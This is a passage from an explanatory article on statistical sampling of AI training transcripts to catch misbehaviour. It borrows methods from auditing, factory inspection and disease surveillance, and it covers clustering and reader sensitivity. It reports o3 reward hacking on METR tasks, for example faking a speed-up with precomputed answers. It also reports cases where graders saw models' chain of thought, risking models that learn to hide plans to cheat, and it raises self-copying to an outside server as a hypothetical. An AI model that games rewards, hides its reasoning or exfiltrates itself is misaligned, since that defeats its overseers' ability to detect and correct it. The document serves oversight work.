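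If the reader finds nothing, the run passes after 326 transcripts. One finding adds about 254 clean transcripts to that requirement, so the run then passes after about 580. The run fails if the reader makes two findings within the first 185 transcripts. The risks are close to those of "read 630, allow two", but the reader gets through only about 400 transcripts on average if 0.1% of them show the behaviour, and about 250 if 1% do.

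Reading in stages saves the most work when the run is clearly good or clearly bad, and when the alternative is a plan that allows several findings. To pass a clean run at a 1% target with a 95% detection probability, the team must still read the usual 299 clean transcripts. NIST notes that staged plans are more complicated and that nobody knows in advance how much inspection a given day will require. A team that has to book readers for a fixed week may prefer a fixed sample.

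### How accountants set the rule

Auditors face a similar problem when they test a company's internal controls. For example, if a company requires a manager to approve every payment, auditors who want to rely on that control examine a sample of payments for missing approvals, each of which is called a *deviation*. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for audits of companies listed in the United States, requires auditors to set a *tolerable rate*, the highest deviation rate they would accept without changing how far they plan to rely on the control. They might choose 5% or less if they want to rely on it heavily and have little other evidence, or accept 10% or more if they have other tests to draw on.

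Suppose an auditor sets a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and checks 60 items. If he finds no deviations, he may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. If he finds two or more, he may conclude that the risk is too high. The PCAOB leaves the case of exactly one deviation to his judgment. The formula suggests caution in that case, since at a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 contains no deviations 4.6% of the time but one or none 19% of the time.

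Auditors also estimate the *expected rate*, the rate they think they will find, usually from the previous year's results. The closer the expected rate is to the tolerable one, the more precisely they have to measure, and so the more items they need. *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, gives sample sizes for a tolerable rate of 5% and a 5% risk of wrongly relying on the control. An auditor who expects no deviations needs 59 items, one who expects a rate of 1% needs 93, and one who expects 3% needs 361. Acceptance numbers give the same result, since at these settings a sample of 93 allows one deviation and a sample of 124, the size for an expected rate of 1.5%, allows two.

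A developer should make the same estimate. Suppose earlier models invented a citation in 0.3% of episodes, and the developer will tolerate 1%. A plan to read 300 transcripts and allow no findings would then fail 59% of runs that are no worse than usual, and the team would soon start ignoring it. The developer needs a plan that allows some findings. AICPA says that an auditor who expects a rate above the tolerable one generally skips the test and doesn't rely on the control. Likewise, a developer that already knows a behaviour is too common should fix it before paying people to sample for it.

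*Discovery sampling* is the plan for behaviour that should never occur. It suits serious, rare errors, where a single example would change what the auditor does next. The auditor assumes an expected rate of zero, so the plan is the same as "allow none". With a tolerable rate of 2%, the auditor must check 149 items.

US health regulators once used a looser version. Healthcare providers that had settled fraud cases often agreed to regular reviews of their bills to government programmes. According to the *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ* from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), a reviewer first checked a "discovery sample" of 50 randomly chosen items. If the net financial error was 5% or more, the reviewer had to draw a sample large enough to estimate the total overpayment and also review the provider's billing systems. Under a clause in one such agreement, reproduced by Law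 Insider, a result below 5% does not make that error rate acceptable, and the provider should still analyse the errors found. Later agreements dropped both the two-step design and the error threshold, according to a presentation published by HCCA, a healthcare compliance association.

### Weighting episodes by possible harm

The plans so far count every finding equally. That works when an auditor is testing whether people follow a procedure, but when he wants to know whether the accounts are wrong by a large amount, an error in a $1 million invoice matters more than one in a $100 invoice. Accounts also tend to contain a few very large invoices and many small ones, so a simple random sample would contain mostly small invoices.

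One solution is for the auditor to treat every dollar in the account as a separate item, draw dollars at random and examine the invoices that contain them. A $10,000 invoice is then a hundred times as likely to come up as a $100 one. Auditors call this *probability-proportional-to-size sampling*. According to AICPA, the method applies the theory for counting deviations, but its conclusion is in dollars.

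Training has no exact equivalent of dollars, but a developer could weight each episode by how much harm the model could have done in it. For example, 1,000 episodes in a run of 100,000 might give the model internet access. If the developer gives each of those a weight of 100 and every other episode a weight of 1, about half of all draws will come from the internet episodes, although they make up only 1% of the run.

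Suppose the model misused its access in 20 of those 1,000 episodes. A simple random sample of 300 would contain about three internet episodes and have a 6% chance of including any misuse. A weighted sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance.

The upper bound after a clean sample also changes meaning. With 300 clean draws it is still about 1%, but it is now 1% of the total weight of 199,000. That is compatible with misconduct in about 20 internet episodes or in about 1,990 of the others, so the developer can't report the 1% as a share of episodes. The developer learns less about minor misconduct and more about serious misconduct, which is often worthwhile.

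The usefulness of a weighted sample depends on how accurate its weights are. An auditor can read an invoice's value from the ledger, but a developer has to guess how much harm an episode could have done. If the developer gives a low weight to an environment with an unnoticed route to the internet, readers will see very few of its transcripts. Auditors have a related problem, because, as the PCAOB points out, they can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

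Sometimes it is best to examine all of the most important items instead of sampling them. Under PCAOB rules, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk. The AICPA gives the example of a company that bought $2 million of equipment and property. Five purchases made up $1.6 million of that, and 400 made up the rest. The auditor might examine all five large purchases and then decide whether to sample the others. Likewise, if only a few hundred episodes gave the model access to systems outside the training environment, people can read all of them.

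### Where the comparison with training breaks down

The rules for factories and accounts assume that the thing being inspected doesn't change during the inspection, as with the defect rate of a lot of telephone parts in a warehouse. A model changes throughout training, so by the time a team has read 300 transcripts from the first half of a run, the developer is training a different version. AICPA discusses a similar case, in which a company replaces one control with another partway through the year. The auditor can draw one sample from the whole year or a separate sample for each control, depending on the period for which he wants to rely on them. A developer that wants to know how often training rewarded a hack needs a sample from the whole run, while one that wants to know how the finished model behaves should sample mostly from the end.

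Inspectors can also repair a bad lot. Dodge and Romig assume that after a failed sample, someone inspects every remaining piece and replaces the defective ones. A developer can delete a bad transcript, but if the model has already trained on that episode, deleting it doesn't undo the effect. The developer has to return to an earlier saved version or train the model further to remove the behaviour, and either may take far more work than reading the transcripts.

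The trades also define a defect before they start looking. AICPA requires a precise definition. If the procedure calls for a "Paid" stamp on each invoice, the deviation is a paid invoice without the stamp. Developers should be just as precise about the behaviours they already know about. "The model edited a test file that the task did not ask it to change" is a workable definition, but "the model cheated" will lead two readers to count different things.

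But people who read transcripts are also looking for behaviour that nobody has thought of. The detection formula still works for such behaviour if the reader recognises it as misconduct, but the acceptance number is much harder to apply. Suppose twenty kinds of oddity each occur in 0.1% of episodes, and no episode contains more than one. Someone who reads 300 transcripts has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one oddity, so almost every run will fail if a single oddity is enough to fail it. But if the team decides after reading which oddities count, it can pass almost any run.

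AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017) excludes scanning the records for unusual items from audit sampling, because the auditor does not project the result to the rest of the accounts. A transcript reader can check for known behaviours and look for new ones in one sitting, but the team should record the two sets of findings separately. The team applies the acceptance number only to behaviours it defined beforehand. If a reader finds something new, the team writes a definition and, if it needs to know the rate, draws a fresh random sample, because the transcript that prompted the definition was bound to meet it.

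A single instance can also be serious enough to require action regardless of the count. Dodge and Romig warn that sampling may be unsuitable for characteristics vital to a product's function when inspecting every piece is feasible. If a model copies itself to an outside server once in ten million episodes, it matters little that the rate is far below any target. Auditors similarly distinguish honest errors from what the PCAOB calls irregularities. Discovering an irregularity "ordinarily requires a broader consideration of possible implications" than discovering an error, regardless of how many the sample contains.

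A developer also should not borrow the numbers that these trades use. A tolerable rate of 5% makes sense for missing approvals because most unapproved payments are proper and the auditor has several other tests to rely on. The PCAOB cautions that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, for the same reason. A check designed around a 5% rate requires about 60 transcripts and would have a 94% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of transcripts.

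### What the first finding should lead to

One objection to the "allow none" rule is that it stops too many acceptable runs. One finding in 300 transcripts is also weak evidence about the rate. If the behaviour occurred in only 0.017% of episodes, a sample of 300 would still have a 5% chance of containing at least one instance. If it occurred in 1.57%, the sample would have a 5% chance of containing no more than one. So in a run of a million episodes, a single finding is compatible with anything from about 170 instances to about 15,700. A developer that abandons the run over one finding could lose months of work because of a trivial problem, but one that continues could be ignoring thousands of instances.

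The first finding should open a targeted search, and the result of that search should decide what happens to the run. If a reader sees the model edit a test file, for example, the team can search every transcript in the run for edits to test files, which takes a computer little time, and read the matches. It can also look closely at other attempts at the same task and at other tasks with the same grader. One unusual error may well point to others. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* makes this point about accounts, where a misstatement with an unusual cause may still indicate other unusual misstatements.

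A search like this takes far less work than restarting a training run, and the earlier arithmetic showed that a strict rule is practical when the response takes little work. A false alarm in a quarter of acceptable runs is tolerable if each one leads to two days of searching. Unlike the count, the search can also show whether the behaviour came from one broken environment that the developer can repair or appears across the whole run.

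A team close to a deadline can dismiss a finding by searching narrowly, finding nothing more and passing the run. The rule therefore has to cover the search as well. It should state in advance which transcripts the team will search, how many matches people will read, what result stops the run and who decides. It should also specify how to count transcripts that are missing or cut short. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who can't examine a selected item, and has no suitable alternative test, ordinarily counts it as a deviation. Without a similar rule, a developer could pass a run because the worst transcripts were unreadable.

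For minor behaviours such as invented citations, a team can reasonably wait for a third finding in 630 transcripts before searching. For a behaviour that could do serious harm outside the training environment, the team should search after the first finding and pause training until the search is finished, because every further episode may strengthen the behaviour.

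## Transcripts that share an environment or a stage of training

Misbehaviour in training tends to cluster, so after a first finding, the search starts with other attempts at the same task. An *environment* is a task together with the files, tools and tests that the model works with. If the model can overwrite the tests in an environment, it can do so in every attempt at that task. If a grader gives full marks to any confident answer, the model can exploit this in every environment that uses the grader. Habits also cluster in time. A model may pick one up late in a run and show it in thousands of later episodes but no earlier ones.

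A *cluster* is a group of episodes that tend to behave alike for one of these reasons. Clusters matter little when a reader draws individual transcripts at random from the whole run, but they matter a lot when she takes several from each of a few environments.

### How strongly misbehaviour clusters

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, counted reward hacks by task when it tested OpenAI's model o3 before release. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports eight hacks in 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, though METR may have missed some. All eight came from two tasks. The model hacked in six of 18 runs on one task and two of six runs on the other. METR found no hacks in the 1,063 runs on other tasks.

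METR found 39 hacks in 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and all 39 were in three of the tasks. One of these was to make a program run faster. o3 cheated in all 21 runs of that task, for example by computing the answer in advance and storing it so that the program only appeared fast. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the entire scoring function, but adds that harder tasks or different supporting software could also explain the difference. These runs were tests of a finished model, not training episodes, but a model can exploit a loophole in a task in either case.

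Developers also treat many hacks as faults in particular environments. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from Mythos Preview, describes how the company checks environments for loopholes before training. The check found many problems, which Anthropic fixed, but it missed some environments that the model then trained on. When Anthropic detects a hack during training, it thinks the right response is to find and fix the cause, such as a faulty reward signal.

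### The intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

Statisticians measure clumping with the *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, two episodes from the same environment are no more alike than two from different environments. If ρ is 1, either every episode in an environment shows the behaviour or none does.

Values in between also have a simple meaning. Suppose a reader finds the behaviour in one transcript and then opens another from the same environment. Her chance of finding it again is:

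p + ρ(1 − p)

With a base rate of 1% and ρ = 0.5, that chance is 50.5%. In a transcript from another environment, it is still about 1%. When a behaviour occurs in only a few environments, ρ is therefore close to the rate inside those environments. In METR's HCAST tests, o3 hacked in a third of its runs on the two affected tasks, so ρ was roughly 0.33, although 24 runs are too few for a precise estimate.

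The *design effect* turns ρ into a cost. For a sample with m transcripts from each cluster:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Each transcript shares its cluster with m − 1 others, and ρ measures how much each of them repeats what the reader already knows. The design effect is the factor by which this repetition increases the variance of the estimated rate. Dividing the number of transcripts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent transcripts that would estimate the rate equally well.

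Suppose a team reads 300 transcripts, ten from each of 30 environments, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 55. If all 300 transcripts are clean, the upper bound on the behaviour's rate is about 5.3%, not the 1% the team would get by treating the transcripts as independent.

Field researchers use the same formula to decide how much to enlarge a sample. *A large seroprevalence survey of brucellosis in cattle herds* covers a study of this bacterial disease in northern Nigeria. The researchers would have needed 93 farms if farms were independent, but for practical reasons they planned to visit about 13 in each local government area. Earlier work had estimated the correlation for brucellosis in cattle at 0.09, and they raised it to 0.15 to allow for sampling in several stages. The design effect was 1 + 12 × 0.15 = 2.8, so they needed 261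 farms.

### More environments or more transcripts from each

The design effect describes how precisely a sample estimates a rate. A planner who wants to know the chance of finding at least one instance can calculate it directly. Suppose a share a of environments is exploitable, and a share r of the episodes in those environments shows the exploit. If a reader takes m transcripts from each of k randomly chosen environments, then:

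detection probability = 1 − [1 − a(1 − (1 − r)ᵐ)]ᵏ

The term (1 − r)ᵐ is the chance that none of the m transcripts from an exploitable environment shows the exploit. If every episode in such an environment shows it, r is 1 and the term is 0. The detection probability is then 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ, which does not depend on the number of transcripts read from each environment.

The table compares five ways of reading 300 transcripts. The base rate is 1% in both of the right-hand columns.

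| Environments | Transcripts from each | Chance if 1% of environments are exploitable and every episode in them shows it | Chance if 2% are exploitable and half the episodes in them show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 3 | 63% | 83% |
| 60 | 5 | 45% | 69% |
| 30 | 10 | 26% | 45% |
| 10 | 30 | 10% | 18% |

In the extreme case, a team that reads ten transcripts from each of 30 environments has a 26% chance of catching the exploit, but it would have a 95% chance if it read one transcript from each of 300 environments. Planners should therefore spread the reading over as many environments as possible.

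Vets face the same choice with herds, but they often settle it differently because visiting a farm is expensive. In *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*, Casey-Bryars, Tratalos and colleagues (2025) planned a search for a livestock disease spread by midges. They assumed that early in an outbreak, 5% of herds would be infected and 30% of the animals in those herds would carry the virus, or 1.5% of all animals. To have a 95% chance of finding it, they planned to test nine animals from each of 62 herds, 558 in total. Testing one animal per herd would take only about 200 tests, but it would also take about 200 farm visits. They accepted the extra tests to keep the number of visits as low as possible.

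Casey-Bryars and colleagues also report that a French programme with a target for animals but not for herds may have failed to detect a strain of the virus present between 2013 and 2015. Clustering may not have been the only weakness, because the target, infection in 20% of animals, was high. The French authorities later lowered the target and took herds into account.

A reader may need time to understand an environment's task before she can recognise cheating in its transcripts. Suppose this takes half an hour per environment, each transcript takes another ten minutes to read, and the team has 100 hours. If 2% of environments are exploitable and half the episodes in them show the exploit, the team's best plan is to read two transcripts from each of 120 environments, which gives an 84% chance of catching it. Reading one from each of 150 gives 78%, and ten from each of 46 gives 60%.

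Reading several transcripts per environment has an even greater advantage when the exploit is rare within each exploitable environment. If only a tenth of the episodes there show it, reading one transcript from each of 150 environments gives a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, and reading seven from each of 60 gives 47%. Reading more than one per environment is therefore better when understanding the task takes most of the time.

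Extra reading in each environment can't make up for too few environments. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* sets out a European plan to test deer and their relatives for a fatal brain disease, taking 30 animals from each of up to 100 randomly chosen areas. If the disease is present in 3% of areas, a sample of 100 areas has a 95% chance of including an affected one. If it is present in only 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 areas is affected, in which case testing every animal in them would find nothing.

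Developers rarely know ρ before the reading starts. The cautious assumption is that it is 1, which means counting environments instead of transcripts. This is too pessimistic for a habit that appears in every kind of task, such as inventing citations, because ρ is then close to 0 and ten transcripts from one environment provide nearly as much information as ten from different ones. Counting environments can also be too optimistic. If 300 environments share 30 graders and the loophole is in a grader, the reader has seen only 30 clusters. A report of a spot check should therefore give the number of environments and graders it covered as well as the number of transcripts.

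### Stages of training

Behaviours also cluster by stage of training. When Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 4.6, it found some kinds of unacceptable sexual content in early versions of the model. Anthropic cautions that observations from training largely reflect behaviours that were still changing, so they don't directly describe the finished model. Someone who read transcripts from only one stage could have missed the problem or, if that stage was early, mistaken it for a lasting trait.

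Suppose a run lasts 50 days and a habit appears on only one of them, in half of that day's episodes, perhaps because a faulty grader was in use. The base rate over the whole run is 1%. A team that reads 300 transcripts from one randomly chosen day has about a 2% chance of seeing the habit. If it reads 30 from each of ten days, the chance is about 20%. If it reads six from each of the 50 days, the chance is about 98%, because the team is certain to cover the bad day and six transcripts from that day are very unlikely to all be clean.

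A random draw from the whole run spreads the reading across environments and days, and in this example it gives a 95% chance of catching the behaviour. A team that can't wait for the run to finish can draw a few transcripts every day.

### When graders could see the model's reasoning

Anthropic has disclosed two training errors that show how much the source of a sample matters. Both involved the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers often try to keep graders from seeing this reasoning, because a grader that sees it may penalise a model for writing that it plans to cheat. The model may then learn to stop writing about cheating without learning to stop cheating, which leaves fewer warning signs for people who later check its reasoning.

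In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes all came from three sub-domains: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

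In February, Anthropic had already disclosed a much smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6, though it had not yet noticed the far more common one. The smaller error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, which came disproportionately late in training. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

These were faults in the training process, not behaviours of a model, but the arithmetic is the same because in each episode the grader either received the reasoning or did not. An ordinary transcript contains the reasoning whether or not the grader saw it, so the auditor has to check a record of exactly what the grader received.

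Outside researchers argued that an audit of 100 random samples of the graders' input would probably have caught the 8% error. The table shows whether that claim holds under several ways of drawing the samples. The figure of 40 training sub-domains in the second row is an assumption for illustration.

| Error | How the auditor draws 100 samples | Chance of including an exposed episode |
|---|---|---|
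| 8% of episodes | At random from all episodes | 99.98% |
| 8% of episodes | Ten from each of ten random sub-domains | At most 59% |
| 8% of episodes | From everywhere except the three affected sub-domains | None |
| Under 0.01% of episodes | At random from all episodes | Under 1% |
| Under 0.01% of episodes | At random from the last tenth of training, if every exposure happened there | Under 10% |

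The claim is right for a truly random sample, since 36 samples would have given a 95% chance of catching the error. But an auditor who chose a few convenient sub-domains could easily have missed it, and one who left out the three affected sub-domains would have missed it however many samples she read. The researchers acknowledged that an audit would have been much less likely to catch the smaller error. They suggested aiming some audits at especially influential parts of training, such as the end, but an audit of 100 samples would still probably have missed it, as the last row shows.

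Their claim also depends on the auditor knowing that graders should not see the reasoning. Otherwise she could open an exposed sample and see nothing wrong. The researchers thought that poor communication might have been part of the problem. The audit also needs a representative sample, which may not exist before the first full training run because the developer may still be adding environments. The audit would then come too late for the first model but could still protect the next one. The researchers guessed that noticing the error in the training of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, which might have kept the error out of Mythos Preview's training.

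They also proposed an automated test, in which a program changes only the chain of thought in random episodes and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is probably using the chain of thought. A developer can run this test on every environment instead of relying on a sample to include the faulty ones.

The test can miss a grader that receives the reasoning but usually ignores it. One commenter argued that this happened at Anthropic, since a grader for an office task only needs to check whether the model completed it. Others replied that a model acting as grader could well penalise a stated plan to cheat, and Anthropic says such models did receive the reasoning in some cases. Inspecting the grader's input avoids the problem, because it shows whether the grader received the reasoning even if the score didn't change.

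OpenAI has since disclosed a comparable error. Graders had seen the models' reasoning during part of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found this by building a system that automatically detects when graders have access to a model's reasoning and using it to scan earlier training runs. It investigated and concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring.

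## Misbehaviour that the reader overlooks

The sample sizes so far are minimums, because they assume that the reader notices every instance of the behaviour she reads. *Reader sensitivity*, s, is the chance that a reader notices the behaviour in a transcript that contains it.

### Reader sensitivity in the formula

A random transcript leads to a finding only if it contains the behaviour and the reader notices. The chance of both is p × s, so ps takes the place of p:

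detection probability = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If a reader notices only a fraction s of the instances, the number of transcripts to read grows by a factor of about 1/s. A reader who notices half of them needs as many transcripts as if the behaviour were half as common. At a base rate of 0.1%, this raises the number needed for a 95% chance of finding an instance from 2,995 to about 5,990.

| Reader sensitivity | Transcripts for a 95% chance at p = 0.1% | Chance of a finding in 2,995 transcripts |
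|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 3,328 | 93% |
| 0.7 | 4,279 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 5,990 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 9,985 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 29,956 | 26% |

The upper bound after a clean sample grows in the same way. For 300 clean transcripts, an s of 0.5 raises it from about 1% to about 2%.

The formula comes from veterinary surveys, which try to show that a region is free of a disease using a test that misses some infected animals. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Vets instead calculate the chance that a survey misses an infection that is present. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a plan for one such survey, for African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste. The planners assumed a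 population of 5,000, an infection rate of 10% and a test that catches 98% of infections, so they needed 29 samples. With a test that caught only half of infections, they would have needed nearly 60.

Tests can also raise false alarms. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* credits Cameron and Baldock with a method that allows for false alarms. The method sets how many positive results a survey may contain before researchers conclude that the disease is present. Transcript readers rarely need it, because they can show a suspicious transcript to a colleague and drop it if it is innocent.

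### Rarity makes people miss more

The formula treats p and s as independent, but experiments suggest that s falls as p falls. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked twelve people to look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the displays contained a tool, the observers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the displays contained one, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

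Later studies tested people who search for a living. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. In the closest parallel to a transcript check, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

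The two settings differed in prevalence, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder when they believe a real patient depends on them.

Readers of transcripts look for many kinds of misconduct at once, and each kind may be rare even if something odd turns up every day. In the phone game Airport Scanner, which poses a similar task, players searched simulated bags for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players missed these rare items even though half of all searches contained some illegal item, as one of the researchers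 told Medical Xpress (2013), so boredom with empty bags doesn't fully explain the misses. A reader of transcripts who did as badly, with s at 0.27, would need to read about 11,000 transcripts to catch a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of episodes.

Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. But *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large effect overall. Rarity made people demand more evidence before reporting a target, but did not reliably make them worse at telling a target from a look-alike. Small studies tended to show the most extreme shifts in how much evidence people required, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Few of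 the studies tested rates below 1%, although most of the behaviours that worry developers are that rare.

People's attention also wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and linked misses of the rare targets to lapses of attention.

### From images to transcripts

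A transcript reader can make the same mistakes as a baggage screener, although the screener looks at an image for seconds and the reader may spend ten minutes following a sequence of events. She can stop looking too soon, for example by skimming the last forty tool calls of a session that seems to be going well. She can also see the evidence and explain it away, because almost every odd step she has seen before was a harmless mistake.

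There is some evidence from text. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person in that group saw only about three attacks, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Readers also make mistakes when targets are not especially rare. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of how people sort email, participants kept 26% of the phishing messages and threw away 22% of the genuine ones.

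The effect may be weaker in transcript reading, because readers seldom learn what they have missed. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right, since a long run of "correct, nothing there" teaches them to expect nothing. In some experiments where people sorted items without feedback, they even did the opposite, widening their definition of a category as it became rarer. Similarly, a reader who has seen no serious hack for a week might start to report trivial ones.

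Researchers have had people review transcripts of AI agents, but often to check a dataset or an automatic judge. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers judged whether machine-generated transcripts of coding agents were realistic and contained a hack. They agreed well with one another, but slightly more than half of the 517 transcripts in the final set contain hacks, a far higher rate than in training. For *HACKTRACE* (2026), an outside annotator labelled 305 coding transcripts without seeing the automatic judge's labels. The sample was chosen to cover all the judge's categories, so it can't show how often someone would overlook one hack among a thousand clean transcripts.

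How much of a transcript a person must read also depends on the hack. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used language models to judge whether agents took them. In one task, the judges agreed on 41 hacks. All of them showed up in the course of the agent's work and not directly in its code, so a person who read only the final code would probably have missed them. The steps that the judges cited typically covered about half of the transcript.

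Misbehaviour can be much easier to spot when the reader sees the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that its reasoning models often state plainly that they plan to cheat, for example by writing "Let's hack". In the underlying paper, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a language model checking for hacks could do far better with the reasoning than with the actions and outputs alone. The reasoning probably helps people too, so a team should report whether its readers saw it.

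None of this gives a value of s for a particular team and a particular kind of transcript. The team has to measure it.

### Planting known instances

The method is the one Evans and colleagues used in the clinic. An organiser, who will not be one of the readers, mixes transcripts known to contain the behaviour in with the rest. The readers then read as usual, and the share of planted transcripts they report is an estimate of s. The organiser removes any reported planted transcripts from the findings.

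A small number of planted instances leaves a wide margin of error. If readers find 16 out of 20, the estimate of s is 80%. But readers with a true s of 60% would find 16 or more about one time in twenty, so s could plausibly be as low as 60%. At a base rate of 0.1%, people must read 3,744 transcripts if s is 80% and 4,992 if it is 60%. Even finding all 20 would show only that s is probably above 86%. If readers find 80 out of 100 planted instances, the lower limit rises to about 72%, but reading those 100 transcripts takes roughly 17 hours at ten minutes each.

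Planting also makes the behaviour more common, which can make readers more alert. Twenty planted instances among 3,000 transcripts are almost 0.7%, more than six times a base rate of 0.1%. In a check of 300 transcripts they would be over 6%, and readers would soon notice something unusual. Small checks therefore tend to overestimate s. A team that reads regularly does better to plant a few transcripts each week, as Evans and colleagues did, and pool the results.

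A harder problem is that planted instances may be easier to spot than real ones. If a developer writes them, they will contain hacks the developer already knows about. If a language model generates them, some will be unconvincing. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* reports that only about 81% of its samples were accepted on review. More were rejected among subjective kinds of hack, such as manipulating the runtime, so the remaining samples may lean towards clear cases. Real hacks from earlier runs look authentic, but they may also be easier to spot than most, because somebody has already found them.

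Evans and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including planted scans taken a year or two before the patient's diagnosis, which a radiologist had read as normal although the cancer was visible in hindsight. Developers can do the same once they understand a hack, by searching older transcripts for it and planting those that readers passed as clean. An estimate of s based only on easy cases is best treated as an upper bound.

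Planted instances can also keep readers alert. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this in a laboratory version of cancer screening. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the experimenters added images with known targets, raising the share of images that contained a target from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, people with the planted images searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before declaring an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds for the others. They tended to find more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe saw no convincing gain in the ability to tell targets from look-alikes, and did not recommend a clinical trial.

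The same result is more encouraging for transcripts. A false alarm in breast screening means more tests for a frightened patient, but a colleague can recheck a transcript in ten minutes, so a team can reasonably tell its readers to report anything doubtful. It could also open each session with a few known cases, half of them containing a hack, and reveal the answers afterwards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in earlier work by Wolfe's group, only short bursts of this kind with feedback increased the detection of rare targets. The practice cases have to stay separate from the hidden ones used to measure s.

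### One reading or two

Having two people read every transcript catches more of the misbehaviour in each transcript. If each reader independently notices an instance with probability s, both miss it with probability (1 − s)², so at least one catches it with probability 2s − s². With s at 0.5, that is 75%.

But the second reading takes time that could have gone to a new transcript. When a transcript contains the behaviour, two readers catch an average of s − s²/2 instances per reading, while one reader catches an average of s. The table compares two ways to use 4,000 readings to look for a behaviour with a base rate of 0.1%.

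| Reader sensitivity | 4,000 transcripts, one reading each | 2,000 transcripts, two readings each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 64% |

Single reading always wins, although its advantage shrinks as s falls, because a second reader then seldom repeats what the first has already caught.

The comparison overstates the benefit of double reading because it assumes that two readers miss different things. Chen and Howe, drawing on earlier work by Wolfe's group, note that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. If both readers overlooked exactly the same instances, the second reading would catch no additional ones.

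A second reading makes more sense when a team has no further transcripts worth reading. If only 300 episodes gave the model access to systems outside its training environment, and one person has read them all, a second reading is the only way to find misbehaviour that the first reader missed. Second readings also help settle false alarms, but only the transcripts that the first reader reported need one. If she reports 2% of 3,000 transcripts, a colleague has 60 to check, which takes about ten hours.

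Readers could also use the same hours to read more slowly. For a large run, the aim is to catch the most instances per hour, which depends on s multiplied by the number of transcripts read in that hour. Someone who reads six transcripts an hour and notices 40% of instances catches slightly fewer per hour than someone who reads three and notices 90%. Extra time helps only if it raises s, and Chen and Howe report that simply making people search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult search task. A team can use planted instances to test which pace suits its readers.

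### Behaviour that no reader can recognise

More reading makes up for misses only if they happen by chance. A reader whose attention wandered during one transcript may well catch the same hack in the next. But if she cannot recognise the behaviour, s is zero, so ps and the detection probability are also zero, however many transcripts she reads.

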